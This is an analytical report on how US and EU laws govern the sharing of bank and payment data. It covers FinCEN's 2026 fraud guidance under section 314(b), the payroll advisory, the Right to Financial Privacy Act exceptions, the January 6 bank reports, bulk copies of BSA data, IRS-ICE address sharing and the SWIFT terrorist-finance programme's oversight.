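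Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes guidance that "significantly broadens" the programme without changing any rule or law. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that Daniel Stipano, a former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the national bank supervisor, considered it largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position. Both descriptions are defensible. The change from the 2020 fact sheet was fairly small, but FinCEN had rejected much the same reading in 2012, so most of the change came between those two years.

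### FinCEN's reasoning and the gap in it

Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) sets out FinCEN's argument that a bank that suspects fraud may share what it knows. Money laundering includes knowingly using the proceeds of a specified unlawful activity in a transaction intended to promote that activity, and the list of such activities includes many kinds of fraud.

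The conclusion does not strictly follow. A swindler who tricks a pensioner into sending $20,000 has committed fraud, and laundering begins when someone later deals with the money in a way the statute forbids. *“Fraud” and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*, by America's Credit Unions, quotes the fact sheet's statement that "fraud offenses are SUAs for money laundering offenses" (SUA stands for specified unlawful activity). That is true, but it means that fraud can produce money for someone to launder, not that the fraud itself is laundering.

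FinCEN has a better argument based on the word "possible" in the statute. People who commit fraud for money nearly always move the proceeds, often within minutes and through an account at another bank. By the time a bank could show that the second transfer involved proceeds, the money would usually be gone. A bank that suspects fraud therefore has good reason to suspect that laundering will soon follow. The argument is stronger for some international payments, because section 1956 also forbids sending money into or out of the country to promote a listed crime, even if the money is clean.

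But this reasoning would apply equally to almost any crime on the list that people commit for profit. If suspicion of the crime is always enough, the words "money laundering" exclude very little that the list includes, and Congress had little reason to use them. They would still exclude crimes that are not on the list and crimes that produce no money. The main legal question is whether those exclusions are enough to give the words a sensible meaning.

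No court had ruled on the question when the fact sheet came out. Stipano told American Banker that the safe harbor "has never been tested judicially" and pointed out that it covers suspected laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud as such. A judge would not have to defer to FinCEN, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). FinCEN's change of position since 2012 would also make its reading less persuasive. But the question could stay open for a long time, because before suing, a customer must discover that one bank has told another about the account, and the safe harbor excuses the banks from telling the customer.

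The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance but asked Congress and other agencies to remove any doubt about the legal protection, American Banker reported. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thought the fact sheet gave banks much of the clarity they had wanted, but acknowledged that guidance is not binding in the way a law or regulation is. A later administration could rewrite it, and a bank that had shared information freely might then have to defend itself in court without FinCEN's support.

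An amendment would probably be easy to justify. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission estimated that losses in 2024, including unreported ones, could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Few legislators would want to oppose a bill to help banks stop fraud, but they would have a chance to ask what customers should get in return, such as a right to correct a false suspicion. FinCEN's reinterpretation gave them no such chance, although FinCEN did publish and explain its reading.

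### What banks share and how they may use it

Fraud was already the main subject of the programme by September 2026. Pape (2026) reported in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* that, by FinCEN's count, less than half of the information banks share under section 314(b) relates to laundering or terrorist financing, and most of it relates to fraud. Counting fraud separately from laundering is hard to reconcile with the argument that suspected fraud is suspected laundering. The figure does not show that the June fact sheet caused the change, since banks had been legitimately sharing information about fraud proceeds since at least 2009.

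The fact sheet allows banks to share almost any kind of information except a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. This includes video footage, the location of a customer's device, alerts from monitoring software and decisions to close an account. Banks may share it in real time, even with a bank that has no connection with the person.

FinCEN's regulation allows the recipient to use the information only to identify and report money laundering or terrorist financing, to comply with anti-laundering rules, or to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction. The recipient could not use it to set the price of a loan, for example. But the permission to refuse accounts goes beyond the wording of the statute, which mentions only identifying and reporting. Suppose one bank wrongly suspects a shopkeeper of fraud, closes her account and tells ten others. Each may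 turn her away months later without explaining why, so she may have trouble finding a bank that will hold her money, even though nobody has frozen it.

Sharing is also becoming less voluntary in practice. On 9 July 2026 the OCC's *Notification* (2026) encouraged banks to share suspicions of fraud, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent a similar letter to the banks it supervises. Sidley's *Beyond AML* describes FinCEN's position as "an expanded interpretation" and warns that examiners may ask whether a bank's policy is too narrow. Compliance officers, whose only legal risk was once a lawsuit for sharing too much, may now have to explain to a regulator why their bank does not share more.

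### Reporting signs of unauthorised employment

The immigration measures began with FinCEN's reporting system, which has a wider purpose than section 314. In November 2025 FinCEN issued an alert about cross-border transfers by people in the country illegally. On 19 May 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, which gave the Treasury 60 days to publish warning signs of suspicious activity connected with unauthorised workers and their employers (Mayer Brown, 2026). FinCEN and three federal bank regulators published the advisory 17 days later, on 5 June (FinCEN, 2026).

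The advisory describes two main methods. Some workers use stolen or false identity documents to get on the payroll, and some employers pay workers off the books. In the second method, the employer hires a labour broker, who sets up a shell company, a firm with no real business. The employer writes cheques to the shell company for work such as framing or painting. The broker cashes or deposits them, keeps 4% to 10%, and pays the workers in cash, by cheque or through a payment app. Nobody withholds payroll tax. The broker may also buy insurance for a few workers and let employers use the certificate to cover hundreds.

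FinCEN lists 18 red flags for banks, most of them concerning agriculture, construction, domestic service, hospitality and staffing. They include:

- a Social Security number that does not match official records
- repeated payments through an app from a small, recently formed company
- a large company whose payroll tax deposits look too low for its workforce
- a small company that writes many cheques for under $1,000 to people who cash them
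- an account whose holder used an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) and does little except send money abroad

The ITIN is a tax number that the IRS issues to foreigners who cannot get a Social Security number. It does not show that the holder may work, but many holders have no need to work, and some live abroad. The advisory encourages banks to consider whether using an ITIN in place of a Social Security number is a risk factor. It asks them to put a special code in any related SAR and encourages them to send tips about employers directly to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

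The Treasury defends this as applying existing law to serious crimes. Identity theft can leave victims with higher tax bills or without benefits, and employers who dodge payroll tax undercut those who pay it. FinCEN says that banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious off-the-books activity in 2025, and that some of the money reaches criminal organisations. It also says that no single red flag proves anything, that customers of the same type do not all carry the same risk, and that the list does not change what the law or supervisors require.

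Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The $2.5 billion figure covers suspected crimes, not proven ones. FinCEN also cites a $127 billion gap between employment taxes due and paid in 2022, but that figure covers all employers and self-employed people, including those authorised to work.

Critics doubt in particular the assurance that the advisory creates no new obligations. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Advisory on Employment of Non-Work Authorized Populations* calls it a "meaningful escalation in regulatory expectations" and advises banks to update their risk assessments and review their ITIN policies. American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance on detecting illicit payrolls* also notes that the agencies deny creating new duties while urging banks to scrutinise such accounts. The critics' view is more persuasive, because three of the agencies that signed the advisory examine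 banks, and a bank that ignored it would have to justify that to them. Closing an ITIN holder's account is cheaper than investigating it, and could push people back to cash after they had chosen to pay tax.

The advisory, however, is easier to justify under the purpose limits than the fraud fact sheet. The Bank Secrecy Act has covered criminal, tax and regulatory investigations since 1970, so a bank can report suspected payroll tax evasion without a link to laundering. But the bank needs that link to share its suspicion with other banks under section 314(b), and an investigator needs it to have FinCEN circulate a name under section 314(a).

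### Tracing one payroll account through the definitions

Suppose a two-month-old drywall company deposits $30,000 a week in cheques from three builders. Every Friday it writes $900 cheques to 31 people, who cash them. The company keeps the remaining $2,100. This matches the red flag about small companies that write many cheques for under $1,000.

The pattern is weak evidence that anyone lacks permission to work. Workers on an ordinary construction crew might earn $900 each, and a citizen without a bank account would cash the cheque too. If the company also pays no payroll tax, the evidence of tax evasion becomes much stronger, but the bank still knows nothing about the workers' status.

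Even if some of the workers lack permission to work, the employer may not have committed a crime. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 bars employers from *knowingly* hiring such workers. The usual penalty is a civil fine, with criminal punishment for a pattern or practice of violations. The amounts on the company's cheques don't show whether its owner knew that the workers lacked permission.

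The connection to money laundering is weaker still, because neither that hiring offence nor payroll tax evasion is a specified unlawful activity. The list of those activities does include related crimes, such as identity document fraud, harbouring unauthorised immigrants for financial gain, and using the mail or electronic communications to defraud an insurer. It also includes running an unlicensed money transmitting business, which seems the most likely to apply here. If the 31 people actually work for the builders, and the company exists only to pay them, its owner may be transmitting money without a licence. To find out, the bank would need to learn who supervises the workers or whether the company installs any drywall.

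Next, the bank would have to identify proceeds of crime. The builders may have earned the $30,000 by selling houses, in which case it was lawful when it arrived. The clearest candidate is the $2,100 the company keeps. That is 7% of the total, within the range FinCEN gives for a broker's fee, but an honest subcontractor could make the same profit. Prosecutors may take a much broader view of what counts as proceeds. In one of the advisory's case studies, a court ordered a defendant to forfeit $89 million, the approximate value of all the cheques the scheme had cashed.

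Finally, someone must use the proceeds in a way that the laundering statute forbids. If the company used false drywall invoices to move the fee, the invoices would be good evidence that it was trying to hide the fee's source. The size of the cheques would add little to that evidence. FinCEN calls small, repeated payments like these "microstructuring", but wages of $900 are far below the $10,000 threshold for cash reports whether or not anyone is trying to avoid a report.

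The same case study shows that the suspicion can be far removed from a laundering charge. The two defendants pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and one also admitted filing false tax returns. Neither pleaded guilty to money laundering, although their scheme ran for seven years and cost the government more than $38 million.

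Under the 2012 ruling, the drywall company's bank could have relied on the safe harbor only once it had some reason to suspect that a transaction involved criminal proceeds. Under the 2026 fact sheet, it can share information as soon as it suspects a listed fraud, such as cheating an insurer. The advisory makes it easy to share too soon, because it groups tax evasion, insurance fraud and unauthorised employment together as "payroll fraud", though only the insurance fraud is clearly on the list. A bank that treated everything under that label as a listed fraud could circulate the names of 31 workers because of some small cheques. That would exceed even FinCEN's reading of section 314(b), but the workers would probably never find out.

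### How the European Union widened access to account registers

The European Union made a similar change through legislation. In 2018, as part of its rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, it required member states to set up central registers or search systems showing who holds which bank accounts. Directive 2019/1153, adopted the following year, required each state to let designated authorities search them directly to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute serious crime. The directive defines serious crime using the list of offences within the remit of Europol, the EU's police agency, which includes murder, fraud and vehicle crime. The authorities can therefore look up a murder suspect's accounts without suspecting money laundering. The registers show account holders and account numbers, not payments. Only specially authorised staff may search them, case by case, and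 the authorities that run the registers must log every search. In 2024 the EU amended the directive so that the designated authorities will also be able to search other member states' registers through a linked system. Like the American clause, the directive borrows a list from another law, so a change to that list can widen access. But the EU's legislators stated the new purpose openly and attached safeguards to it, whereas section 314 still mentions only terrorism and money laundering.

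## How bank data reaches other users through exceptions, copies and resharing

Congress passed a general law on federal access to bank records after the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect those records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business had used defective subpoenas to get Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that Miller could not object, because the records belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily given the banks the information. The banks had kept the records because the Bank Secrecy Act required it.

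The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 gave customers some of the protection that the Court had denied them. A federal agency that wants a person's bank records generally needs the customer's consent, a search warrant, a subpoena or a formal written request, and must usually notify the customer. An agency that obtained records under the act may pass them to another agency only after certifying in writing that they are relevant to a legitimate inquiry within the receiving agency's jurisdiction.

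### The exceptions to the 1978 act

The act has eighteen exceptions, by the count of the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Three of them matter most here.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 does not apply to reports that other laws require, including currency transaction reports (CTRs) and suspicious activity reports (SARs). Its resharing rule covers only records obtained under the act, so it does not apply to these reports either.

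A bank may also volunteer a tip to any agency if it has information that "may be relevant to a possible violation of any statute or regulation". The tip may identify the people and accounts involved and the nature of the suspected offence, but the bank may not attach the full records. Customers cannot sue over the tip or over the bank's failure to tell them about it.

Finally, agencies that work on foreign intelligence or international terrorism can ask for records without following the usual procedure. The FBI must certify that it wants them for one of these purposes, and the bank generally may not tell the customer.

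An agency that uses an exception complies with the act even if the customer gets no notice and no chance to object. The Supreme Court has not closed this gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for location history held by phone companies but left *Miller* in place.

### Bank of America's list

The exceptions for reports and tips became the subject of a political dispute over what banks gave the FBI after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published their findings in two reports, both titled *Financial Surveillance in the United States*, in March and December 2024.

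George Hill, a retired FBI analyst, testified that Bank of America had compiled a list of everyone who used one of its cards in the Washington area between 5 and 7 January. He said the bank listed first anyone who had ever bought a gun with one of its cards. Joseph Bonavolonta, who had run the FBI's Boston office, confirmed that headquarters had sent his office customer data from the bank, selected partly by purchases at gun shops. Hill said the bank had acted without a directive from the FBI. Steven Jensen, who then headed the FBI's domestic terrorism operations section, also believed the bank had volunteered the data.

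An email shows that the FBI supplied the criteria. On 15 January, after a call with Bank of America that morning, an FBI employee listed three "thresholds" on which the bureau was ready to act: purchases in Washington on 5 or 6 January, hotel or Airbnb bookings in the area, and any purchase from a weapons seller in about the previous six months. Peter Sullivan, the FBI official who dealt with the banks, testified that the bank then filed a SAR naming 211 people who met the three thresholds.

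The Republican staff still wrote in December, as they had in March, that the bank had handed over the names of everyone who used its cards in the region around that time. Sullivan's figure makes this hard to believe, because one of the country's largest banks would have had far more than 211 customers using cards in Washington over those days. The figure fits the Democrats' account better. At the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that a person had to meet all three conditions, and that the FBI was trying to prevent a second attack at the inauguration on 20 January.

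However, Hill remembered a "huge list", and he may have seen something other than the SAR. The committee subpoenaed the filing and offered to let the bank black out personal details. The bank refused, citing the secrecy rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, so neither the committee nor the customers could see the best evidence.

The FBI later withdrew the data from its field offices. Jensen said he acted because the leads "lacked allegations of federal criminal conduct" and because he was concerned about where the information came from. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told the committee that the bureau had shared the data for information only and recalled it "to avoid even the appearance of any kind of overreach". Jensen's explanation is more damaging because a SAR is supposed to concern a possible violation of law. The recall took the leads out of the FBI's systems, but a SAR stays in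 FinCEN's database.

### Did the FBI get round the 1978 act?

The majority argues that the FBI used banks to get around the subpoena requirement. The FBI could not have demanded the records of everyone who fitted a pattern without a subpoena, but it could tell a bank which pattern to look for and receive the results as a SAR, which needs none. On this view, the suspicion came from the government rather than the bank.

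The Treasury answered that filing a SAR is the bank's responsibility, and that FinCEN and the banks had shared methods that banks "could consider using" to spot activity relevant to the attack or to threats against the inauguration. Sullivan also testified that the decision was the bank's alone. But between 30 and 50 institutions had joined a call with FinCEN and the FBI on 8 January, and he could not recall any institution that failed to produce SARs during that period. Banks face large fines for failing to report and have immunity when they report, so few probably declined.

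Democrats put into the hearing record several emails in which the FBI asked banks about named suspects. One suspect, Eduard Florea, later received 33 months in prison for threatening to kill a member of Congress and illegally possessing ammunition. Agents arrested another, Samuel Fischer, the day after the FBI's email and found more than 1,000 rounds of ammunition and an illegally modified rifle. These cases are good evidence that the threat was real and that bank records could help, but they are weaker support for searching bank records by pattern, because the FBI already had specific grounds to suspect both men.

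The inauguration also cannot have been the reason for requests made months later. In April and May 2021 Sullivan sent names to Standard Chartered, which twice confirmed a match and asked for a subpoena before giving more. Both times he asked for a call, in one case "to try to get more information on name matches". The majority's case is stronger here than on the Bank of America list. The exchange also shows that a bank could insist on legal process.

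The parties disagreed less about what the law should be. The Democrats' witness was Michael Fanone, a former police officer whom rioters had beaten at the Capitol. He defended voluntary requests in this investigation and said he had always preferred them because they meant less paperwork. But when the chairman asked whether a bank should need a warrant before handing over customers' names on the basis of their purchases, Fanone and the four other witnesses said yes. Plaskett argued that no warrant was necessary because the records belong to the bank and customers learn when they open an account that it may disclose them.

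### Search terms and merchant codes

The March report also describes material sent to banks generally, including a suggestion to search messages on Zelle, a payment service, for words such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP", and a warning that buying books, "including religious texts", and subscribing to media with extremist views could indicate homegrown violent extremism. FinCEN distributed guidance on searching by merchant category code, which card companies use to classify shops. The examples covered small arms sales and sporting goods chains such as Cabela's and Dick's. The code identifies the kind of shop but not the purchase, so a bank cannot tell from it whether a customer bought a rifle or a tent.

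Some of the material came from banks. KeyBank wrote a slide listing "domestic extremist" groups, and FinCEN passed the slide to other institutions. Two days after the inauguration, an employee of the Japanese bank MUFG sent FinCEN a spreadsheet of vendors at Washington's airports, railway station and bus stops, and a FinCEN official replied that it was "terrific".

The documents show that FinCEN circulated search terms, some concerning political and religious expression, that would match a great many law-abiding people. The majority went further than the documents support when it concluded that the government had aimed financial surveillance at millions of Americans with conservative views. The staff did not establish how many banks ran the searches or how many customers they reported as a result, and wrote only that banks had "likely" filed SARs on broad classes of people. The motive is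 also disputed. Democrats pointed out that the attackers had carried Trump banners, which may explain the terms but hardly makes a payment labelled "MAGA" suspicious.

### Searching the database and copying it

Once a bank has filed a SAR, many agencies that had nothing to do with the original suspicion can read it. Most use FinCEN's search portal, FinCEN Query. An agency signs an agreement with FinCEN and names the employees who need access, each of whom gets a login. They can search by name, part of an address or keyword. FinCEN logs every search.

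FinCEN told the committee that 14,415 people had access in 2023 and that they ran 3,362,735 searches that year, or about 9,200 a day. The December report also cites a figure of at least 25,000 authorised users, from FinCEN's annual review, without explaining the difference.

Oversight bodies have sometimes pushed for more access. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that agencies had searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% in four years. GAO worried that police forces without direct access were missing useful reports, and recommended that FinCEN promote wider use. In 2025 FinCEN changed its procedures to help identify agencies that should get direct access. The change was consistent with the act's stated aim of producing "highly useful" reports.

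The nine federal agencies that keep their own copies do not have to use the portal. They download an encrypted file every day under a programme called Agency Integrated Access. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) describes this as the transfer of "entire copy sets" of the data. The nine include the FBI, the IRS, the National Security Agency and ICE. FinCEN will not name one of them because its involvement is classified. In September 2023 about 27,000 people had access through these agencies, which is more than the lower count of people with logins to FinCEN Query.

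Suppose an FBI analyst looks up a former spouse. If she uses FinCEN Query, the search appears in FinCEN's own log, and FinCEN can question it and close her account. If she uses the FBI's copy, any record of the search is in the FBI's system. FinCEN's deputy director, Jimmy Kirby, testified that FinCEN has less visibility into that use and that the agencies control access. FinCEN also has no current count of the users. An outside auditor would need the cooperation of nine agencies, one of them secret, and each may keep its logs differently.

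The majority inferred that the programme exists to let agencies avoid FinCEN's oversight. A more ordinary explanation is that an agency with its own copy can compare millions of reports with its case files at once. The effect on oversight is the same whatever the motive. In March 2025, four years after the events that prompted the inquiry, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) asked the FBI for its download agreements and how many of its employees had access.

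FinCEN relies on written agreements to limit what agencies do with the copies, but the inspector general's audit found that it had not always obtained them. FedScoop reported that the OCC had bulk data for more than a decade without a completed agreement. The auditors warned that an agency without one could misunderstand its duties, including the limits on passing the data on. Orrick's *Treasury's OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026) reports that the audit found "multiple compliance and oversight deficiencies". The inspector general has planned another audit, the last of four, on how FinCEN monitors the use of the data, and it is the most likely of the four to reveal whether anyone has used the copies for improper purposes.

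### A stricter design for company-ownership data

Congress took more care with a newer database. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 requires certain companies to tell FinCEN who owns or controls them, so that criminals cannot hide behind shell companies. The act lists who may receive the information and for what:

- federal agencies engaged in national security, intelligence or law enforcement
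- state, local and tribal police, if a court has authorised them to seek it for an investigation
- federal agencies acting on behalf of foreign investigators, prosecutors or judges
- financial regulators
- banks checking a customer, if the company consents
- Treasury staff whose duties require it, including for tax administration

Using or disclosing the information without authority is a crime. The act limits who may receive the information to a closed list and restricts how they may use it, although the terms "national security" and "law enforcement" are broad.

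GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) describes the safeguards FinCEN built. Before it gets access, an agency must sign an agreement, describe its security procedures and have its head certify that they comply. Users record a justification for each search. Every month FinCEN checks a sample of searches for weak justifications, search terms that don't match the stated reason, and excessive use. It must also audit each agency every year.

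From the first review in May 2025 to March 2026, FinCEN found no problems. This is better evidence than exists for the Bank Secrecy Act's main database, because reviewers were comparing searches with the reasons for them. But the reviews began almost a year after the searches. In December 2025 FinCEN was still auditing the first four agencies, one of which had not answered its questionnaire. It also had no written rule on which violations would make an agency lose access, and was drafting one in March 2026.

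The limits have hardly been tested, because agencies rarely use the database. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot. Monthly searches peaked at 836 in September 2024, fell to 8 in March 2025, and stood at 80 a year later. GAO's figures add up to 3,724 searches in 22 months, less than half the number FinCEN Query handled on an average day in 2023. Two agencies gave up their access in mid-2025, and the FBI let its agreement expire in February 2026.

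The main reason is that most companies no longer have to report. In March 2025, after lawsuits had disrupted the filing deadlines, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all American companies and American owners. The rule cut the number of companies that had to report by about 99%, from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Congress had written both the reporting duty and the protections, but FinCEN made this change without a vote in Congress. As of 1 June 2026, FinCEN had not made the rule final.

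The information that companies had already filed is still in the database. In March 2026 it held about 16.4 million reports, and authorised users could search all of them. Only about 15,000 came from foreign companies, so almost all came from companies that no longer have to report. FinCEN says it will decide what to do with those reports once the rule is final. Drafters who want data deleted when the duty to report it ends have to include a deletion rule.

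### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

The tax-secrecy law, 26 U.S.C. 6103, is stricter still. Congress rewrote it in 1976, after President Nixon's White House sought tax files on political opponents. It makes tax returns and related information confidential unless the statute permits disclosure, and an official who breaks the rule can go to prison. One exception lets the IRS give certain information to another federal agency for a non-tax criminal investigation, but not for civil deportation. The agency must ask in writing, supply the taxpayer's name and address, and explain why the information is relevant.

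On 7 April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE could use this exception to get the addresses of people under criminal investigation, for example for staying in the country after a final order to leave. ICE then requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. The request was so large that it was doubtful everyone in it was really under criminal investigation. Staying after such an order can be a crime as well as a ground for removal, so ICE could describe much of its ordinary work as criminal investigation.

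Immigrant groups challenged the agreement in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. They argued that agencies could not use the exception to find an address, because it was for agencies that already knew where someone lived and wanted other information. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025. The appeals court upheld that refusal on 24 February 2026, holding that the groups were unlikely to succeed because the exception permits the IRS to disclose an address.

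A second case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, concerned what the IRS had done in practice. In November 2025 another judge of the same Washington court suspended the sharing policy, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. On 26 February 2026, two days after the appeals court's ruling in the first case, she wrote that the IRS had violated section 6103 about 42,700 times by disclosing addresses without checking that ICE had supplied a proper one. The two sets of rulings are compatible, because an agreement can be lawful as written even if officials ignore its conditions when they carry it out.

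A court could check the address requirement far more easily than an officer's intention to prosecute. The challengers could also get evidence in court about a single large transfer. It would be much harder to get evidence about thousands of daily searches of an agency's own copy.

ICE already had the addresses by then. On 5 February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts hearing a separate case ordered ICE not to use or share them while that case continued. At the end of February, both the order and the Washington suspension were in force, and the government was appealing against the suspension.

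## US searches of SWIFT payment data, limited to terrorism and watched by outside overseers

Nine federal agencies keep their own copies of American bank reports, and FinCEN cannot see every search they run. By contrast, the Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) keeps its payment messages in a single system. No other agency may copy them, and overseers from outside the US government check every search. Some of these controls date only from 2010, when the Treasury needed Europe's consent to keep receiving part of the data.

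### From secret subpoenas to an agreement

Banks jointly own SWIFT, which is based in Belgium. Its payment messages may give the name, address and account number of both the payer and the recipient. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began subpoenaing these messages from SWIFT's data centre in the United States. SWIFT kept a copy of every message both there and in Europe, so the Treasury could subpoena the record of a payment from Lyon to Munich. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006.

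A year later the U.S. Treasury gave the EU written commitments to use the data only against terrorism and to keep it no longer than that purpose required. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check compliance. According to the Treasury, his reports of 2008 and early 2010 found its safeguards effective. But the US had made the commitments unilaterally and could have withdrawn them.

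SWIFT strengthened Europe's bargaining position on 1 January 2010, when it began storing messages between European banks only in Europe, where the Treasury could not subpoena them. According to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, the United States was forced to change its practices only after SWIFT moved the data.

The EU and the United States signed a first agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to reject it. Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196 with 31 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work. The second version required Europol to check American requests and added a Commission appointee to the overseers. Parliament approved it on 8 July 2010, and it took effect on 1 August.

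The agreement governs only data stored in the EU. SWIFT says it must still comply with subpoenas for messages held at its American centre. The 2007 commitments apply to those messages, and the overseers check searches of both sets of data.

### What the limit excludes

Article 5 of the agreement, published in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), requires the Treasury to process the data "exclusively for the prevention, investigation, detection, or prosecution of terrorism or its financing". Unlike the GDPR, it does not allow use for other, compatible purposes. The Treasury's published questions and answers rule out searches about any other type of crime "or for any other purpose, including counter-proliferation".

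The programme's rules exclude searches for counter-proliferation, which means stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American sanctions, including those on foreign weapons programmes. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), its director also gives final approval to each request for SWIFT data. Payment messages could help OFAC find out who is buying centrifuge parts for a sanctioned government, but its analysts aren't allowed to look, so they have a strong reason to want to depart from the rule.

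The 2010 definition of terrorism is fairly broad. It covers acts that involve violence, endanger life or risk damage to property or infrastructure, if the aim is to intimidate a population, coerce a government or seriously destabilise a country. It also covers people who finance or otherwise support such acts, and it names no group or ideology. After an evaluation covering 2019 and 2020, the Treasury recommended requesting data from three more jurisdictions to counter racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists. The programme had begun as a way to pursue al-Qaida, but the definition already covered these extremists, so nobody had to amend or reinterpret it.

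### One search from start to finish

The Treasury first obtains the data in bulk. About once a month it sends SWIFT a request for certain types of message from certain regions, with a copy to Europol. The Treasury must explain in the request why the data is necessary, keep the request as narrow as possible, and leave out data relating to the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers. In the three years to November 2021, the requests and their supporting papers averaged 136 pages, and Europol took about two days to check each one. Once Europol approves a request, SWIFT must send the data.

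The Treasury stores the SWIFT data in a secure, stand-alone system. The agreement forbids connecting this system to any other database, altering the data, or copying it except as a backup. It also forbids data mining and automated profiling, so an analyst may not ask for everyone whose payments fit a pattern, as the FBI did when it gave Bank of America its three thresholds.

If the Spanish police suspect a man in Ceuta of sending money to a fighter in Syria, they can ask the Treasury, through Europol, to search the payment data. The software will not run the search until the analyst enters existing evidence that links the man to terrorism. She must also keep the search narrow, perhaps by combining his name with an account number. If she types "or" instead of "and" between them, the search could return the payments of everyone who shares his name. The system aborts any search that could return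 more than 10,000 leads. A log records the analyst's identity, the time, the search terms and the justification.

The overseers then decide whether the evidence is good enough. SWIFT appoints several of them and the Commission appoints one, and all need American security clearances. They review most searches as they happen and the rest within one working day. If an overseer questions a search while it is running, the analyst gets no results until the overseer is satisfied. If the overseer questions it later, the analyst may already have seen some payments, but cannot use them or pass them on until the overseer agrees.

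Suppose the search turns up a payment to an unknown woman in Turkey. With a manager's approval, the Treasury may pass this on as a lead to police, public security or counter-terrorism authorities, who may use it only to investigate terrorism and not as evidence at a trial. To prove the payment in court, the Spanish police would have to get the bank's records through ordinary legal process. They would need the Treasury's written permission to share the lead with anyone else. Before sending a lead about an EU citizen or resident to authorities outside the EU, the Treasury needs the member state's consent or an existing protocol, except in an immediate and serious emergency.

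The controls are weakest after a lead leaves the Treasury. The Treasury attaches handling instructions to the information it shares, but it generally does not tell foreign agencies that any of it came from the TFTP. It also told the reviewers that it could not track where investigators had used leads to gather evidence. The overseers would therefore probably not find out if a police force used a terrorism lead to build a tax case.

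### What the sixth review counted

European and American officials have jointly reviewed the programme six times, in 2011, 2012, 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The sixth review covered December 2018 to November 2021.

| Activity in the three years | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches | 29,807 |
| Searches the overseers questioned | 697 |
| Searches they stopped at the time | 22 |
| Searches they blocked afterwards | 92 |
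| Requests from European authorities | 508 |
| Leads sent in reply to those requests | 47,845 |
| Leads the US sent to European authorities unprompted | 10,884 |

The overseers questioned most of the 697 searches as a routine check. They stopped or blocked 114, or 0.38% of all searches. The main text of the review attributes all 114 to search terms that were too broad. But according to the Treasury's written answers in an annex, the person was too far removed from terrorism in 49% of these cases, or about 56 searches. The other 51% involved terms that were too broad, a misspelled name or two transposed digits in an account number.

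These 56 or so searches are good evidence that the overseers applied the purpose limit itself and didn't just correct typing errors. Trained analysts who knew someone would check their searches still tried, about once every three weeks, to search for people whose connection to terrorism was too weak. The Treasury says it has responded to such cases by giving analysts more training and temporarily suspending their access, but has never had to remove anyone permanently.

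The overseers also delayed some European requests. The main text says that the Treasury responded to all 508, but the annex says that it responded to 464. The Treasury could not process the other 44 during the period because they needed more information to establish a link to terrorism. The terrorism limit therefore restricted the European police as well as the Americans, even though the police's own governments wanted them to have this help.

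European authorities made 15 requests to the programme in the first six months of the agreement, or 2.5 a month. In the latest period they averaged 14 a month, and nearly half of all leads went to Europol. The programme gave leads to Spanish investigators tracing money sent to Islamic State in Syria and to Irish investigators tracing support for al-Qaida. These cases support the argument that the data is valuable, but the Treasury chose which ones to describe.

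### Keeping data too long

The Treasury must delete data within five years of receiving it, unless an analyst has extracted it in a search. In September 2020 it discovered that it had kept a batch of messages from March and April 2015 several months too long. Someone had accidentally saved the batch while moving files to new storage, even though auditors were watching. The Treasury reported the mistake to the auditors and deleted the batch a week later. Analysts could not have searched it, because the Treasury had removed the same messages from the searchable database on time.

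Records that an analyst has opened are a larger problem. Analysts dismiss most of them as irrelevant after a few seconds. But opening a record counts as extracting it, so the five-year rule no longer applies and the Treasury may keep the record for as long as a specific investigation or prosecution requires. In three years the Treasury did not identify any extracted data that it needed to delete, and the European reviewers received no assurance that it ever deleted records that analysts had opened but not used. The Treasury could therefore keep the payment record of someone with no connection to terrorism for longer because an analyst once opened it.

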